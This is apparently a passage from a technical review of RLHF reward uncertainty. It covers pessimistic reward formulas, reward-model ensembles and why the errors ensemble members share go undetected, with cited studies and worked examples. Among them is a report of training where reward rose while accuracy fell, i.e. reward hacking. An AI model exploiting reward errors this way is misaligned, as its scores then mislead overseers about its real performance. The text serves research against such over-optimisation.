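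Worst-case value and worst-case regret can also be compared without assuming a correct ranking, by looking at how well the training comparisons covered the responses that a policy gives. The guarantee for worst-case value gets weaker when the best policy often gives poorly covered responses. The guarantee for regret depends on how much that policy differs from its plausible rivals on such responses. If all of them give a response 40% of the time, an error in its reward affects them equally and cancels out. But the regret guarantee can also be the weaker one, for example when a plausible rival often gives a poorly covered response that the best policy never gives.

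### Pessimistic rewards

Many other methods lower the reward of each response according to how uncertain it is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of them from one formula. They give each response a probability distribution p over its reward r. An adversary may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between them. The resulting reward is

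min_Q [ E_Q(r) + β · KL(Q, p) ] = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary's best choice of Q multiplies the probability of each possible reward by exp(−r/β), so low rewards count for more. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

μ − σ²/(2β)

With β = 0.5, a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 gets a pessimistic reward of 1.75. A response with mean 1.84 and standard deviation 0.1 gets 1.79 and moves ahead of it.

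Developers often estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores: their average, their minimum, and their average minus λ times their variance. Hahami and colleagues show that their own formula approaches the average as β grows without bound and the minimum as β approaches zero. The variance penalty is the Gaussian case with λ = 1/(2β).

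Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious response a score of 3 and the other two give it −1. The average is 2.2 and the minimum is −1.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Average minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.60 |

The variance penalty is a good approximation when β is large. When β is small, it has the same flaw as the variance rule that Liampas tried, and the penalized score can fall far below every score in the ensemble.

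The formula makes the assumptions behind each rule explicit, but choosing β is still difficult. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. They acknowledge that they did this for simplicity and that the two numbers have different roles. With only five reward models, the estimated variance is also typically off by about 71% of its true value. They recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because these provide even less information about the rest of the distribution than about its variance.

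They derive a second formula from a Bayesian argument. In the Gaussian case it gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises a response's reward. Pessimism is therefore a separate choice that a designer makes to guard against errors in the reward model.

The pessimistic formula guards against low value rather than high regret, because it lowers each response's reward without comparing it with that of the best alternative. It changes the model's behaviour only if the rewards for some responses to a prompt are more uncertain than others. If the rewards all have the same variance, the Gaussian formula subtracts the same amount from each, and training leads to the same policy as it would without the subtraction.

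### What reward-model ensembles miss

Early results for ensembles were encouraging. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a much larger reward model as the gold standard. In some tests, they randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels. When the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses and returned the one with the highest score, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance prevented over-optimisation, but simple averaging did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, both methods also needed a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

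These tests suited ensembles, because the wrong labels did not favour any particular kind of response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences in two of their three tasks and found that ensembles protected less completely. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, one for each pairing of five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but on two of the tasks, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds protected better than those with only different fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than single models.

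All the ensemble members still shared some errors. Language models trained on these ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, explains why adding members does not solve this. It considers training with a KL penalty of strength β, which in theory multiplies the initial probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, up to a common factor. If the reward model overrates one response by 2 points, the odds of that response rise by a factor of 7.4 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 0.5. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues prove that, as an average includes more independently trained reward models, the result approaches training on the reward that such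 models give on average. This removes the problem if the models are right on average, but if they all tend to overrate the response by 2 points, the error remains however many models the designer adds.

Disagreement between the models cannot reveal such an error either. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Afrin and Shihab divide each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and there are J models with equally variable errors of their own, then

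variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Errors that all the models share do not affect their disagreement. If five models all give a response a score of 3, the response may deserve that score, or all five may overrate it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can distinguish these cases from the scores alone without further assumptions. The average, the minimum and the variance penalty all leave the score at 3, as does the exact pessimistic formula for every β.

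The shared part seems to be large in current models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers' model families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

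9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. People disagreed about many of the items, and the judges were general language models prompted for the task, not trained reward models. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, when the models had to choose the better of two responses, which is much closer to what a reward model does.

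Training against several different models can fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using as the reward the average judgement of four models from different families, including the model being trained. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

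Ensembles still help with the errors their members do not share. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems and used reward models to pick one. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points on average. They found no clear evidence that any more elaborate rule picked better answers than simply averaging the models' scores. Averaging picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% of them had a correct answer among the 32. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the gain may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

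To find a shared error, a designer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks an answer or a person who looks up a citation. Afrin and Shihab show how to use two outside measures of quality to put an upper bound on how much the ensemble could overrate the response it picks, provided the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's errors. On the mathematics problems, they compared 80 pairs of answers and got a bound too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.
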